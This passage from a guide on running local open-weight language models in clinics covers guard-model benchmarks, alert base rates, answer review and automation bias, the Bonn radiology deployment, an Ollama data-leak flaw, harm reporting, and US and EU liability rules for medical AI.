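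The clinic has to supply that policy because, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), gpt-oss-safeguard has no default one. OpenAI released some prewritten policies with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), but they are meant to protect teenagers. A policy printed in *CourtGuard* (2026) forbids declaring a treatment safe without stating uncertainty or advising the user to consult a professional. That rule would catch "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" but would probably miss "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but ask your doctor if you are unsure," which is just as wrong. A clinic could write a stricter rule from its hazard log, for example that any answer about warfarin and ibuprofen must warn of bleeding.

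OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples may do better. The smaller version has 20 billion parameters and fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed, but in a small practice the main model may already fill the only such card. A practice that runs gpt-oss-20b could give the policy to that model instead. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the ordinary model scored only about four points lower than the guard version on two general moderation tests. But a model that checks its own answers may repeat its mistakes. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard come in versions with about a billion parameters or fewer, which fit on a laptop.

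### What guard models catch in medical conversations

Guard models do best when the request is plainly dangerous. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 1B on 1,100 high-risk medical questions about topics such as poisoning and overdose. It blocked 98.6% of them, along with 7.4% of 1,000 harmless questions. The harmless questions came from medical exams, so the false-alarm rate could differ for a clinic's own questions.

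Blocking also leaves the person without help. When the researchers added this guard to Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe replies to the high-risk questions fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for safe and useful replies fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. A clinic should therefore write its own message for blocked requests, with a crisis line and a way to reach staff.

Guards are much weaker when the danger lies in ordinary-looking advice. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that pairs each safe answer with an unsafe one. In the drug interaction cases, the consultation stays the same and only the proposed medicine changes. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed dangers and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50 and a perfect guard 100.

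| Model | Drug interactions | Drugs unsuitable for the patient | Average of eight text tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 49.7 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 49.3 | 59.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, an ordinary model | 49.5 | 53.9 | 74.5 |

The ordinary Qwen model is smaller than all three guards but did better on average. The LingSante team's own 4-billion-parameter guard averaged 80.4, but the public test package doesn't include its weights. Even Anthropic's hosted Claude Fable 5 scored only 57.2 on drug interactions.

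One reason for these weak results is that most guards classify a message by its wording, without using information about the patient. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on invented prescriptions paired with patient details. Llama Guard 2 caught 97.4% of the unsafe prescriptions but also flagged 80.3% of the safe ones. An older version caught almost none of the unsafe prescriptions. Removing the patient details barely changed the verdicts of untrained models.

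After training on similar cases, the best models missed about 2 to 4% of unsafe prescriptions and flagged 7 to 12% of safe ones. Khosravi and colleagues describe them as research prototypes that are not ready for clinical care. For known interactions, prescribing software that looks up each pair of drugs in a maintained list is more dependable than any of these guards.

Training on medical data also helped in Choi, Kim and colleagues' *ExpGuard* (2026), where a specialised guard model scored 91.2 on medical questions, compared with 69.1 for Llama Guard 3. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the researchers built the training and test questions in much the same way, and experts checked only the financial labels.

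A simpler approach is to tell the main model which errors to avoid. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested this on six hosted models answering patients' questions. On average, 47.5% of replies still contained at least one of the errors named in the instructions.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a clinic's model gives 10,000 answers a year and 1% of them, or 100, are unsafe. A good guard catches 90% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It raises 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so only about 15% of its alerts are real. In general, if a share p of answers is unsafe, and the guard flags a share s of unsafe answers and a share f of safe ones, then:

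share of alerts that are real = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

If only one answer in 1,000 were unsafe, fewer than 2% of the same guard's alerts would be real.

Crisis messages cause the same problem. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested three filters on 1,800 simulated messages. The table applies their results to 10,000 messages, 200 of them from people in crisis.

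| Filter | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's open guard | 152 | 48 | 2,391 | 6.0% |
| OpenAI's hosted moderation service | 84 | 116 | 10 | 89.5% |
| Verily's crisis filter | 198 | 2 | 78 | 71.6% |

OpenAI's service has few false alarms because it misses more than half of the crises. Using it would also send patients' messages to OpenAI. Most of the researchers worked for Verily, a health technology company, and they tested Verily's filter on messages created for the study. NVIDIA's guard did much better on a second set of messages, but its training data may have included some of them.

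Conversations are also harder to classify than single messages. In tests on human-written conversations in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), Llama Guard 3 1B ranked a risky conversation above a harmless one only about 70% of the time, while the smallest Qwen3Guard did so more than 99% of the time. A clinic should therefore compare several guards before choosing one.

A second check can remove some false alarms. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages on sensitive subjects and a slower reasoning model to examine them. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a similar system for crises, in which the second step looks for figures of speech and accounts of past events. The clinic should match its response to how reliable the alert is. Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but a doctor who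 has to phone 2,500 people will soon ignore the alerts.

Some checks need no AI. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two trainee clinical psychologists settle four rules for a mental health chatbot, including one that a reply to someone in crisis must include a recognised crisis service. A local copy of Llama 3.3 70B answered factual questions about each conversation, a text search looked for the American numbers 988 and 911, and ordinary code applied the rules.

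When the researchers asked the same Llama model to judge replies directly, it wrongly flagged 55 of the 65 replies that already included a crisis service as needing one. The text search avoids that mistake, and even a small clinic could copy it using its own country's crisis line numbers. However, the full system treated uncertain facts as dangerous, and its false crisis alarm rate was 48.1%, compared with 28.4% for the Llama judge. Revising the system's rules and questions also raised the share of replies it blocked on a set of borderline health questions from 6.0% to 16.0%. Changes to a filter therefore need testing, just as changes to the model do.

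### Sampling answers and automation bias

Because guards miss so many medical errors, someone has to read a sample of the answers. The clinic should assign this to one person and set aside time for it, since a task shared by all staff is easily forgotten. Staff ratings are a poor substitute because few people leave them, as the Brussels hospital found.

The reviewer should read every answer that led to a complaint, some of those the guard flagged, and a random selection of the rest. Reading 50 random answers a month, at three minutes each, takes two and a half hours. If 1% of answers contain a serious error, the reviewer has about a 39% chance of seeing one in any month and more than 99% over a year. Sampling can reveal a common fault, but it will often miss a rare one, and it may come too late for the patient concerned. The reviewer also needs the original letter or record to spot omissions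 in a summary.

Clinicians who check answers as they work can prevent harm sooner, but they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. A doctor may follow wrong advice or overlook a drug interaction because the model did not mention it. A guard model could make this worse if staff assume an answer without an alert must be safe.

A clinic can measure how well its staff check answers by planting errors in summaries of invented patients. If a doctor finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The doctor will probably be more alert than usual if they know about the test. Even so, the result is better evidence than simply assuming that doctors catch 90% of errors. The test should use a separate training system so that no planted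 error can reach a real patient's record.

### The Bonn radiology deployment

University Hospital Bonn has published one of the most detailed accounts of a local installation. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with eight graphics cards that ran a compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

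The system is designed on the assumption that an attacker may get into part of it, or that a downloaded component may contain harmful code. Staff connect through an entry point that accepts traffic only from the hospital's network. The chat program and the model run on an internal network with no route to the internet. Firewall rules allow only a few named connections, such as the one used to check staff logins. Automated tests try to reach outside addresses, and the system shuts itself down if a forbidden connection becomes possible.

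The hospital needed approval from five groups before it could process patients' data without removing their names:

- The board of directors approved the funding and use of the system.
- The data protection officer required a written assessment and a limit of 30 days on stored chats.
- The information security officer required a live audit and a document describing the security measures.
- The works council, which represents staff, agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and the hospital collected no statistics to monitor employees.
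- The compliance department required human oversight and a training course, which staff must complete before they can log in.

In July 2025, 22 radiologists, 17 of them still in training, tried the system for a week with ten prepared prompts. They gave translation a median quality score of 9.5 out of 10 and drafting a report's conclusion 6.0. Three of the 16 who used the conclusion prompt reported at least one critical error, meaning one that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected. Two of the 18 who used the prompt for correcting and improving reports did so as well. The radiologists saw little benefit in having the model suggest diagnosis codes, because checking the codes took almost as long as looking them up.

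Nobody reported a critical error in six of the ten tasks, but the numbers were small; only two people rated translation, for instance. The study also relied on users to notice errors, and they could have missed some because of automation bias. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that no independent panel checked the answers.

The monitoring system detected no outside connections during the pilot. This is good evidence of confidentiality, but isolation does not make the answers correct. The hospital now offers the service to more than 10,000 employees and has published the software, with settings for smaller models that run on a single consumer graphics card. A small practice could copy much of the technical design, but it would still need someone to maintain it.

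### Keeping logs and keeping conversations private

The conditions in Bonn show how privacy can limit safety monitoring. If a doctor discovers three months later that a wrong answer caused harm, the conversation will probably have been deleted under the 30-day limit. Statistics on which doctors accept every draft unchanged could reveal automation bias, but they would also let managers watch individual staff, which the works council ruled out.

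A clinic can reduce this conflict by having the reviewer read the monthly sample before the system deletes it. The reviewer can then keep a short note of each error, leaving out the patient's details. If someone reports possible harm, the clinic can save that conversation separately and give access only to the people investigating. The configuration record contains no patient data, so the clinic can keep it indefinitely.

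The conflict between keeping chat logs and protecting privacy is sharpest at home. The chat history may be the only evidence of bad advice, but a partner or parent who uses the same computer may be able to read it. For someone asking about addiction or planning to leave a violent partner, that exposure could be more dangerous than a wrong answer. Nobody else reviews the conversations for safety, so keeping all of them brings little safety benefit. A sensible compromise is to use a separate password-protected account on an encrypted disk, delete conversations routinely, and save only those the user wants to show a doctor or pharmacist. An emergency filter can still check messages and show a helpline number without storing anything.

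### Why a local model can still leak data

Running a model locally does not by itself keep conversations private. In May 2026, The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reported a serious flaw in Ollama that let a remote attacker read the program's memory without logging in. The security company Cyera named the flaw (CVE-2026-7482) Bleeding Llama. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), it could expose data including system prompts, the keys that programs use to access other services, and other users' conversations.

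The Hacker News reported that the flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers, well above the count in the SentinelLABS scan. Neither figure shows how many servers attackers used the flaw against.

GitLab's advisory database lists all Ollama versions before 0.17.1 as affected and 0.17.1 as the fix. According to MITRE's official record (2026), the flaw became public on 25 February 2026, but the numbered entry did not appear until 4 May. A clinic that waited for the official notice could therefore have run a vulnerable version for almost ten weeks after the flaw became public.

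By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the same computer, which keeps remote attackers out. The risk rises when several consulting rooms share one workstation. The practice should then allow connections only from the staff network, never from the guest Wi-Fi or a public internet address. Doctors who work from home can connect through a virtual private network, an encrypted link to the practice. The functions involved in the flaw have no login, so the practice also needs a separate program in front of Ollama that checks who is connecting.

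The practice should install urgent security fixes quickly, even though it must repeat its tests on a new runtime version before staff rely on the model's answers again. If the old version was open to the internet, the practice should also replace any passwords or keys stored on that machine and investigate whether patients' data leaked.

Finally, the practice should restrict the tools the model can use. A model that summarises letters needs permission to read them, but not to change prescriptions, send email or run other programs. Blocking outgoing connections, as Bonn does, makes it harder for an intruder or a faulty tool to send records elsewhere. These measures require staff time but little money, and they do not protect against a colleague who misuses a valid login.

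### Reporting harm from a downloaded model

The Ollama flaw received an identifying number, a list of affected versions and a fix, and several organisations passed on the warning. No widely used equivalent appears to exist for clinical faults in a model's weights. If a clinic discovered that a 4-bit copy of a model often said ibuprofen was safe to take with warfarin, it would have no standard way to warn everyone else running the same file.

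Some existing schemes could still take a report. In England, NHS staff can record harm or a near miss in Learn from Patient Safety Events, a national database. Britain's Yellow Card scheme accepts reports from professionals and the public about medicines and medical devices, which can include software. The American equivalent is MedWatch, run by the Food and Drug Administration. These schemes work best when a product has a manufacturer that the regulator can contact. A general-purpose model that a doctor downloaded for free may not count as a medical device, and its developer may never have offered it for medical use.

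The clinic can also report the problem to the developer and the repackager, often through the discussion page beside the download. These pages are usually public, so the report must leave out anything that could identify the patient. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, accepts reports from anyone, but it cannot make a developer correct a model or contact the people who downloaded it.

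A useful report includes the configuration record, the exact question and answer, and what happened to the patient. Before sending it, the clinic should stop using the model for that task, save the conversation, and search its remaining logs for other patients who may have received the same advice. It should also tell the affected patients. Practices that share their testing could use the same network to warn each other, because they already know who runs which model file.

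People who use a model at home can report a problem directly to Yellow Card or MedWatch, but they may not realise that the model caused it. A doctor or pharmacist who sees an unexplained change in how a patient takes a medicine could ask whether a chatbot suggested it and, if so, which model the chatbot was running.

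## Who is legally responsible for evaluation and for harm

If a doctor acts on a local model's wrong answer and a patient is hurt, the doctor and the practice are the most likely to be liable in both the United States and the European Union. It is much less clear who must test the model beforehand. Most of the relevant rules apply to companies that supply software for a medical purpose, and there may be no such company for a general model that anyone can download for free. European rules that take effect on 9 December 2026 may let injured patients claim compensation from the developers of some free models, but they exclude free software supplied non-commercially.

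### What each party controls

A sensible principle is that whoever can prevent an error should be responsible for preventing it. Control over a local model is split among at least six parties.

| Party | Controls | Cannot control or see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, the original weights, its own tests and its claims about use | Who installs the model and for what |
| Hosting platform | Which files it lists, and the labels and warnings beside them | Copies that people have already downloaded |
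| Repackager | Compression, chat template and any further training | The original training, and who uses the copy |
| Software vendor | The runtime or medical app, its default settings and security fixes | What users ask, and often which model they load |
| Clinic | The task, instructions, documents and checks, and whether to use the model at all | How the developer trained the model |
| Individual at home | Their own settings, and whether to act on an answer | Whether a medical answer leaves something out |

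The developer, the repackager and the clinic should each test for the errors they are best placed to find. For the repackager, this means checking for damage done by compression. A company that sells a dosing app should bear more responsibility than the makers of Ollama, who supply a general program and do not choose its medical use.

The principle works less well when a party has control but little knowledge. A hobbyist who compresses a medical model controls what is in the file, but may be unable to judge whether a drug dose is correct and may not know that any clinic uses the copy.

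Legal responsibility depends only partly on who controls the model. In both legal systems, a device maker's duties depend largely on the purpose it intends for the software. European product liability also depends on whether someone supplied the software commercially.

### The FDA's exemption for decision support

In the United States, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, and its maker may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress exempted some software for health professionals in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets the exemption's four criteria, all of which software must meet to qualify.

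| Criterion | Example that can qualify | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors | Summarising a radiologist's written report | Reading the scan itself |
| It works with medical information about a patient or from accepted sources | Using a discharge summary or a clinical guideline | Relying on sources that nobody has verified |
| It supports a professional's decision without replacing their judgment | Offering a ranked list of treatments | Giving a directive to follow |
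| It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation | Showing the guideline and the patient details it used | Advising on an emergency that leaves no time to check |

The main change from the 2022 guidance concerns software that offers only one recommendation. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider. The software legally remains a device, so its maker depends on a policy that the agency could withdraw. The law firm Covington does not regard the update as a fundamental deregulatory shift (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

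The exemption covers only advice to health professionals, so software that gives medical recommendations to patients or carers counts as a device. The reasoning is that a professional can check a recommendation and reject it, while a patient usually can't. The same copy of a model could therefore be exempt when a doctor uses it but count as a device when a patient does. Under separate policies, the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk software for patients.

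The fourth criterion is the hardest for language models to meet. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe how the makers developed and validated it, on what data, and with what results. Many free models come with little of this information for medical use. The guidance lists software that warns doctors about drug interactions as an example that can qualify, provided it draws on current drug labelling or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. A system that retrieves the current label and displays the relevant passage therefore has a better case than a model that answers the warfarin question from its weights alone and has no such source to show.

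### A general model with no medical manufacturer

The four criteria all depend on the software's intended use, which is hard to determine when a doctor downloads a general model such as Qwen3. The developer can reasonably say it built the model for general use. The hobbyist who compressed the model made no medical claims, and the doctor chose a medical use but does not sell the software.

On one view, a doctor who uses a local model is using a general tool, like a search engine, and not a medical device. American states, rather than the FDA, mainly regulate how doctors practise. On another view, a practice makes its own device when it writes a long system prompt for dosing questions and connects the model to its records. Federal rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering with the FDA if they make or alter devices solely for their own practice. That exemption would reduce the practice's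 paperwork, but it would not show that the tool was safe.

The FDA is unlikely to pursue a single practice over a tool that only its own doctors use. In effect, nobody outside the practice has to approve the tool before patients are exposed to it. The FDA is more likely to act if the practice gives the tool to other clinics or opens it to patients, because the practice then looks much more like a manufacturer.

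### Privacy, discrimination and malpractice in the United States

HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, applies to most American practices whether their software runs locally or on a company's servers. Running a model locally removes the need for a contract with a hosting company, because the model's developer never receives patient data. The practice still needs a contract with any outside technician who can open the records. It must also assess the risks to its electronic records, restrict and log access, and notify patients no later than 60 days after discovering a breach. If an exposed Ollama server let strangers read patients' conversations, the practice could have to notify those patients. HIPAA does not require anyone to check whether the model's answers are right.

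A separate rule, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. It covers providers that receive federal health funding, including many small practices. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* says the definition of these tools is broad enough to include a paper flowchart for sorting patients. Under the rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, providers have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. A model that reads whole patient records almost certainly receives some of these details, so it would help a practice to keep the results of tests that change only a patient's sex or ethnicity.

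The rule is still in force. A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but the federal health department says these were the provisions on gender identity and that the core protections remain (HHS, 2026). Enforcement is harder to predict. Shortly before the May 2025 compliance deadline for providers, the American College of Radiology pointed to the department's changed priorities, its reorganisation and the removal of online compliance resources.

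Some states have gone further on mental health. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. As enacted, it also bars therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions, but lets them use it for administrative help. Nevada passed restrictions the same year. Neither law depends on where the model runs, so an Illinois therapist who sets up a local chatbot for clients to use between sessions could break the law even if no conversation data leaves the office.

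After an injury, malpractice law matters most. The patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the harm. The doctor is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software, since the doctor chose to rely on it. Courts have not yet established how much testing they expect of a small practice that runs a free model. Test results and written limits on use would help the practice's defence, but limits that staff routinely ignored could weaken it.

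A claim against the developer is less certain, because states differ on whether software is a product for liability purposes. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app. That company ran the service itself, so the ruling is little help in predicting liability for a model that someone else downloaded, compressed and configured.

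### When a European clinic becomes a manufacturer

In the European Union, medical software normally needs a CE mark, by which the manufacturer declares that it meets EU requirements. A clinic can become a manufacturer without writing any code. MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), non-binding advice from a group of national regulators, counts it as manufacturing when a health institution makes a device out of another type of product or gives a research-only product a medical purpose. By the same reasoning, a practice that sets up a general model to recommend doses has probably made a device. A model that only drafts appointment letters would not be a device.

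The legal position is less clear for a doctor who occasionally types a question into an unmodified model. The MDCG guidance distinguishes an institution that assigns a new purpose to a product from an individual professional who uses a product in an unintended way. National law may still govern the professional's conduct.

Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation lets health institutions make devices for their own use without a CE mark. OpenRegulatory's *In-house devices under the MDR* includes doctors' offices among these institutions. The main conditions are that the institution must:

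- make and use the device within one legal entity, and not on an industrial scale
- meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, including continuous risk management
- work under an appropriate quality management system
- explain in writing why no equivalent CE-marked device meets its patients' needs
- document the design and performance, and publish a declaration identifying the device
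- review experience in use and correct problems.

The fourth condition is difficult for local models to meet. The guidance defines patients' needs in terms of a specific device or level of performance, and it excludes devices made purely for financial reasons. Saving on subscriptions alone would therefore not qualify. Keeping records on the premises, the most common reason for local deployment, might not qualify either if a CE-marked product does the job equally well.

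The guidance also excludes apps that patients can use outside the institution, so a practice could not use the exemption for a chatbot that patients open at home. Ten separately owned practices also could not pass one in-house tool among themselves. They could share a written protocol for building or testing the tool, because the guidance does not treat a protocol as a device.

### The AI Act after the digital omnibus

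The EU's AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended text. A provider develops an AI system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, even for free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Putting a system into service includes the provider's own use, so a clinic that builds a dosing tool for itself can be both provider and deployer.

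The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), these include most AI devices that must be assessed by a notified body, which is an independent organisation. Software sold to guide diagnosis or treatment usually needs this assessment. A table reproduced by Hogan Lovells shows that in-house devices under Article 5(5) do not meet this test for high risk, so the exemption spares a practice much of the AI Act as well as the CE mark. However, it may not cover tools for sorting emergency patients, which are on a separate high-risk list.

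The digital omnibus, a package of amendments published in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the separate list and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product laws such as the device regulation. MedTech Europe, the medical device makers' trade association, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI got an exemption from the high-risk rules but medical devices did not.

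Once the rules apply, a clinic that uses a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, and stop using it if it appears to present a risk. It must also keep automatic logs for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Keeping logs and protecting data could easily conflict, as University Hospital Bonn's 30-day limit on stored chats shows.

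Every clinic that uses AI already has a lighter duty under EU law, which is to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus, loosened this duty so that clinics no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

The AI Act has two exceptions for open-source releases. The first exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibitions or are subject to its transparency rules. The second exempts developers of qualifying open-source general-purpose models from giving technical documentation to those who build on them, unless the model poses a systemic risk. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The second exception is unfortunate for clinics because the documentation could help them judge whether a model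 suits their work.

### Free software under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products even if they took reasonable care. It expressly counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. MedGemma 2 came out on 3 December, so its first release probably falls under the 1985 directive it replaces, which did not mention software.

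The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". Under its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, posting free software on an open repository does not in itself put it on the market (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, 2024). Charging for the software does, as does taking personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility. A hobbyist who uploads a compressed model in their spare time is therefore probably exempt.

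The exclusion for free software is harder to apply to large companies that give models away. The directive's definition of market supply includes products that a business provides free of charge, and the recitals give sponsoring campaigns as an example. An injured patient could argue that a free model advertises the company's paid services. The company could reply that it only contributed to an open repository and that the exclusion exists to protect innovation. The model's licence also matters. The recitals describe free software as something anyone may run, change and share, so a model with restrictions on medical use might not qualify for the exclusion.

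If a vendor builds a free, non-commercial model into a product it sells, the vendor, not the original developer, is liable for the model's defects. A practice may also count as a manufacturer, since the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A practice that built a dosing tool could therefore be liable to an injured patient even if it had not been careless, while one that installed a finished product unchanged would not face this liability without fault.

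The directive also makes some claims easier to prove. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. It must presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

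Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. They lose this defence if the harm came from a missing safety update and the product was still within their control, which the directive defines to include the ability to supply updates. The developer of an open-weight model can publish repaired weights but cannot install them on a clinic's workstation, so courts will have to decide whether being able to publish them is enough control.

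### What licences and disclaimers can shift

Open licences usually provide no warranty and exclude the developer's liability as far as the law allows. Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss, does both. These terms could defeat a practice's claim against the developer for the cost of replacing a faulty system. They offer the developer much less protection against a claim by a patient, who never agreed to them. Under the new directive, no contract can limit what a liable manufacturer owes an injured person, and according to its recitals, warnings cannot make a defective product safe.

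A statement that a model is not for clinical use can affect who is legally responsible, because it is evidence of the developer's intended purpose. If regulators accept the statement, the developer may not be a device manufacturer, and the practice using the model becomes the party that gave it a medical purpose. The statement alone is not decisive, because promotional and sales material also helps define intended purpose under the AI Act. A company that advertises a model for hospital work would therefore struggle to deny that it intended hospitals to use it.

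Similarly, a clinic's notice telling patients that an AI tool can make mistakes is honest and may be legally required, but it does not excuse a doctor who prescribes a dangerous dose.

### A wrong dose in a three-doctor practice

Suppose a company releases a free medical model in January 2027, and a hobbyist posts a 4-bit copy on Hugging Face. A three-doctor practice installs the copy in Ollama and writes a system prompt for prescribing questions. One doctor asks for the starting dose of methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. The model gives the right number of milligrams but the wrong frequency, daily instead of weekly. The doctor prescribes it daily, the pharmacist misses the error, and the patient is hospitalized with severe bone marrow damage.

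| Party | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Device duties depend on intended use; a product liability claim is uncertain | Liable for a defect if its supply was commercial, unless it has a defence such as later damage to the file |
| Hobbyist | A negligence claim is possible but difficult | Probably exempt from the new directive; national negligence law may apply |
| Hugging Face | Unlikely to be liable for hosting another person's file | Unlikely to be liable for hosting a free file |
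| Makers of Ollama | Unlikely to be liable if the program ran the file correctly | Unlikely to be liable if the program ran the file correctly |
| Doctor and practice | Probably liable for malpractice | Probably liable under national law; the practice may also be a manufacturer |

In both systems the patient's best claim is against the doctor and the practice, and the patient may also have a claim against the pharmacist. Methotrexate's weekly schedule is well known, and a competent doctor would check the dose in an official reference.

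The European practice probably made an in-house device. If suitable CE-marked prescribing software was available, the practice did not meet the conditions of Article 5(5). The patient could then cite this breach of a safety rule and ask the court to presume that the tool was defective.

To find out who caused the error, someone would have to run the same question through the 16-bit original and the 4-bit copy, using the practice's prompt and settings. If only the copy outputs "daily", the developer can argue that compression caused the defect. If both do, the hobbyist's compression probably made no difference. The practice can arrange this comparison only if it recorded the file's hash and its configuration. Under the new directive, the doctor's failure to check the dose would not reduce what a liable developer owes the patient, though the developer could seek a share of the money from any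 other party liable under the directive.

An insured practice could probably compensate the patient. The larger gap is in prevention, because nobody had a clear duty to test the compressed copy on drug doses before it went online. Local testing might not have caught the error, because a test of 300 cases would probably miss a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 answers. Compensation would not fix the file, and other practices may go on using it without hearing about the case.

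### The same error at home

Suppose a man with rheumatoid arthritis has thrown away the box his methotrexate came in. He asks the same 4-bit model on his laptop how often to take it, follows the answer and is injured. No doctor or pharmacist relied on the model, so he has no malpractice claim over its advice, and no professional's insurance will pay him.

Few of the rules for clinics apply to an individual who runs a model on their own laptop. HIPAA does not cover what they type into it, and the EU AI Act exempts people from obligations when they use AI for purely personal purposes. The FDA treats software that advises patients as a medical device, but this gives the individual little protection if the developer intended the model for software builders or researchers.

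In the United States, a user harmed by a model's advice about medication could sue the developer, which would probably argue that the user accepted the licence and should have asked a pharmacist. In the European Union, the user has a better claim under the new Product Liability Directive if the developer supplied the model commercially. A court could reduce the award if the user was partly at fault, but it must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. If a non-commercial group developed the model, the user may have nobody to claim from under the directive.

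He would also have to show what the model told him. If he had deleted the conversation for privacy, he might not be able to reproduce the error, because the model could answer the same question correctly the next time.

### Proposals for closing the gap

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of its device law that would loosen the in-house exemption. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, institutions could supply in-house devices to one another and would no longer have to show that no equivalent product exists. A university hospital could then test a local model thoroughly and pass the finished tool to small practices. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents medical societies, welcomes easier transfers when they serve patients' health. But a faulty tool that no notified body had checked could then reach more patients.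 In May 2026, the proposal was still before the European Parliament and the Council (BEUC, *Consumer Recommendations Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations*, 2026).

Legislators could also give each party small duties that match what it controls. They could require a developer that promotes a model for medicine to publish separate results for the common medical tasks and compressed formats. They could require repackagers to name the original file, the compression method and the template, and to state whether they had tested the copy. They could require platforms to show a warning beside any file with a confirmed dangerous fault and to send that warning to account holders who had downloaded the file.

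A regulator could publish a short test procedure for clinics and promise not to penalise small practices if they follow it, keep a configuration record and report serious errors. Patients would keep their right to compensation. The new directive already allows member states to use or create compensation schemes for people with nobody to sue, preferably without public money. A levy on companies that profit from AI could fund such a scheme, although it would be difficult to decide which injuries a model had caused.

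The main objection to stricter duties is that small users would evade them or give up local models. A three-doctor practice can't afford a large hospital's quality system. If the law required one, some doctors would probably type questions into a chatbot on their own phones, where the practice could neither test the tool nor review its answers. The Nuffield Trust's survey of British general practitioners showed that this already happens to some extent. Hobbyists might also stop publishing the compressed copies that many people need to run a useful model on a laptop.

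This is a good argument against requiring full device approval for every practice or hobbyist. It is a much weaker argument against asking a repackager to state what they changed, which takes a few minutes, or asking a large company to test the medical uses it advertises. The RAND review of developers found that voluntary testing has not been enough so far. Lighter duties for small practices would therefore be reasonable only for files that a developer or a shared testing centre has already examined.
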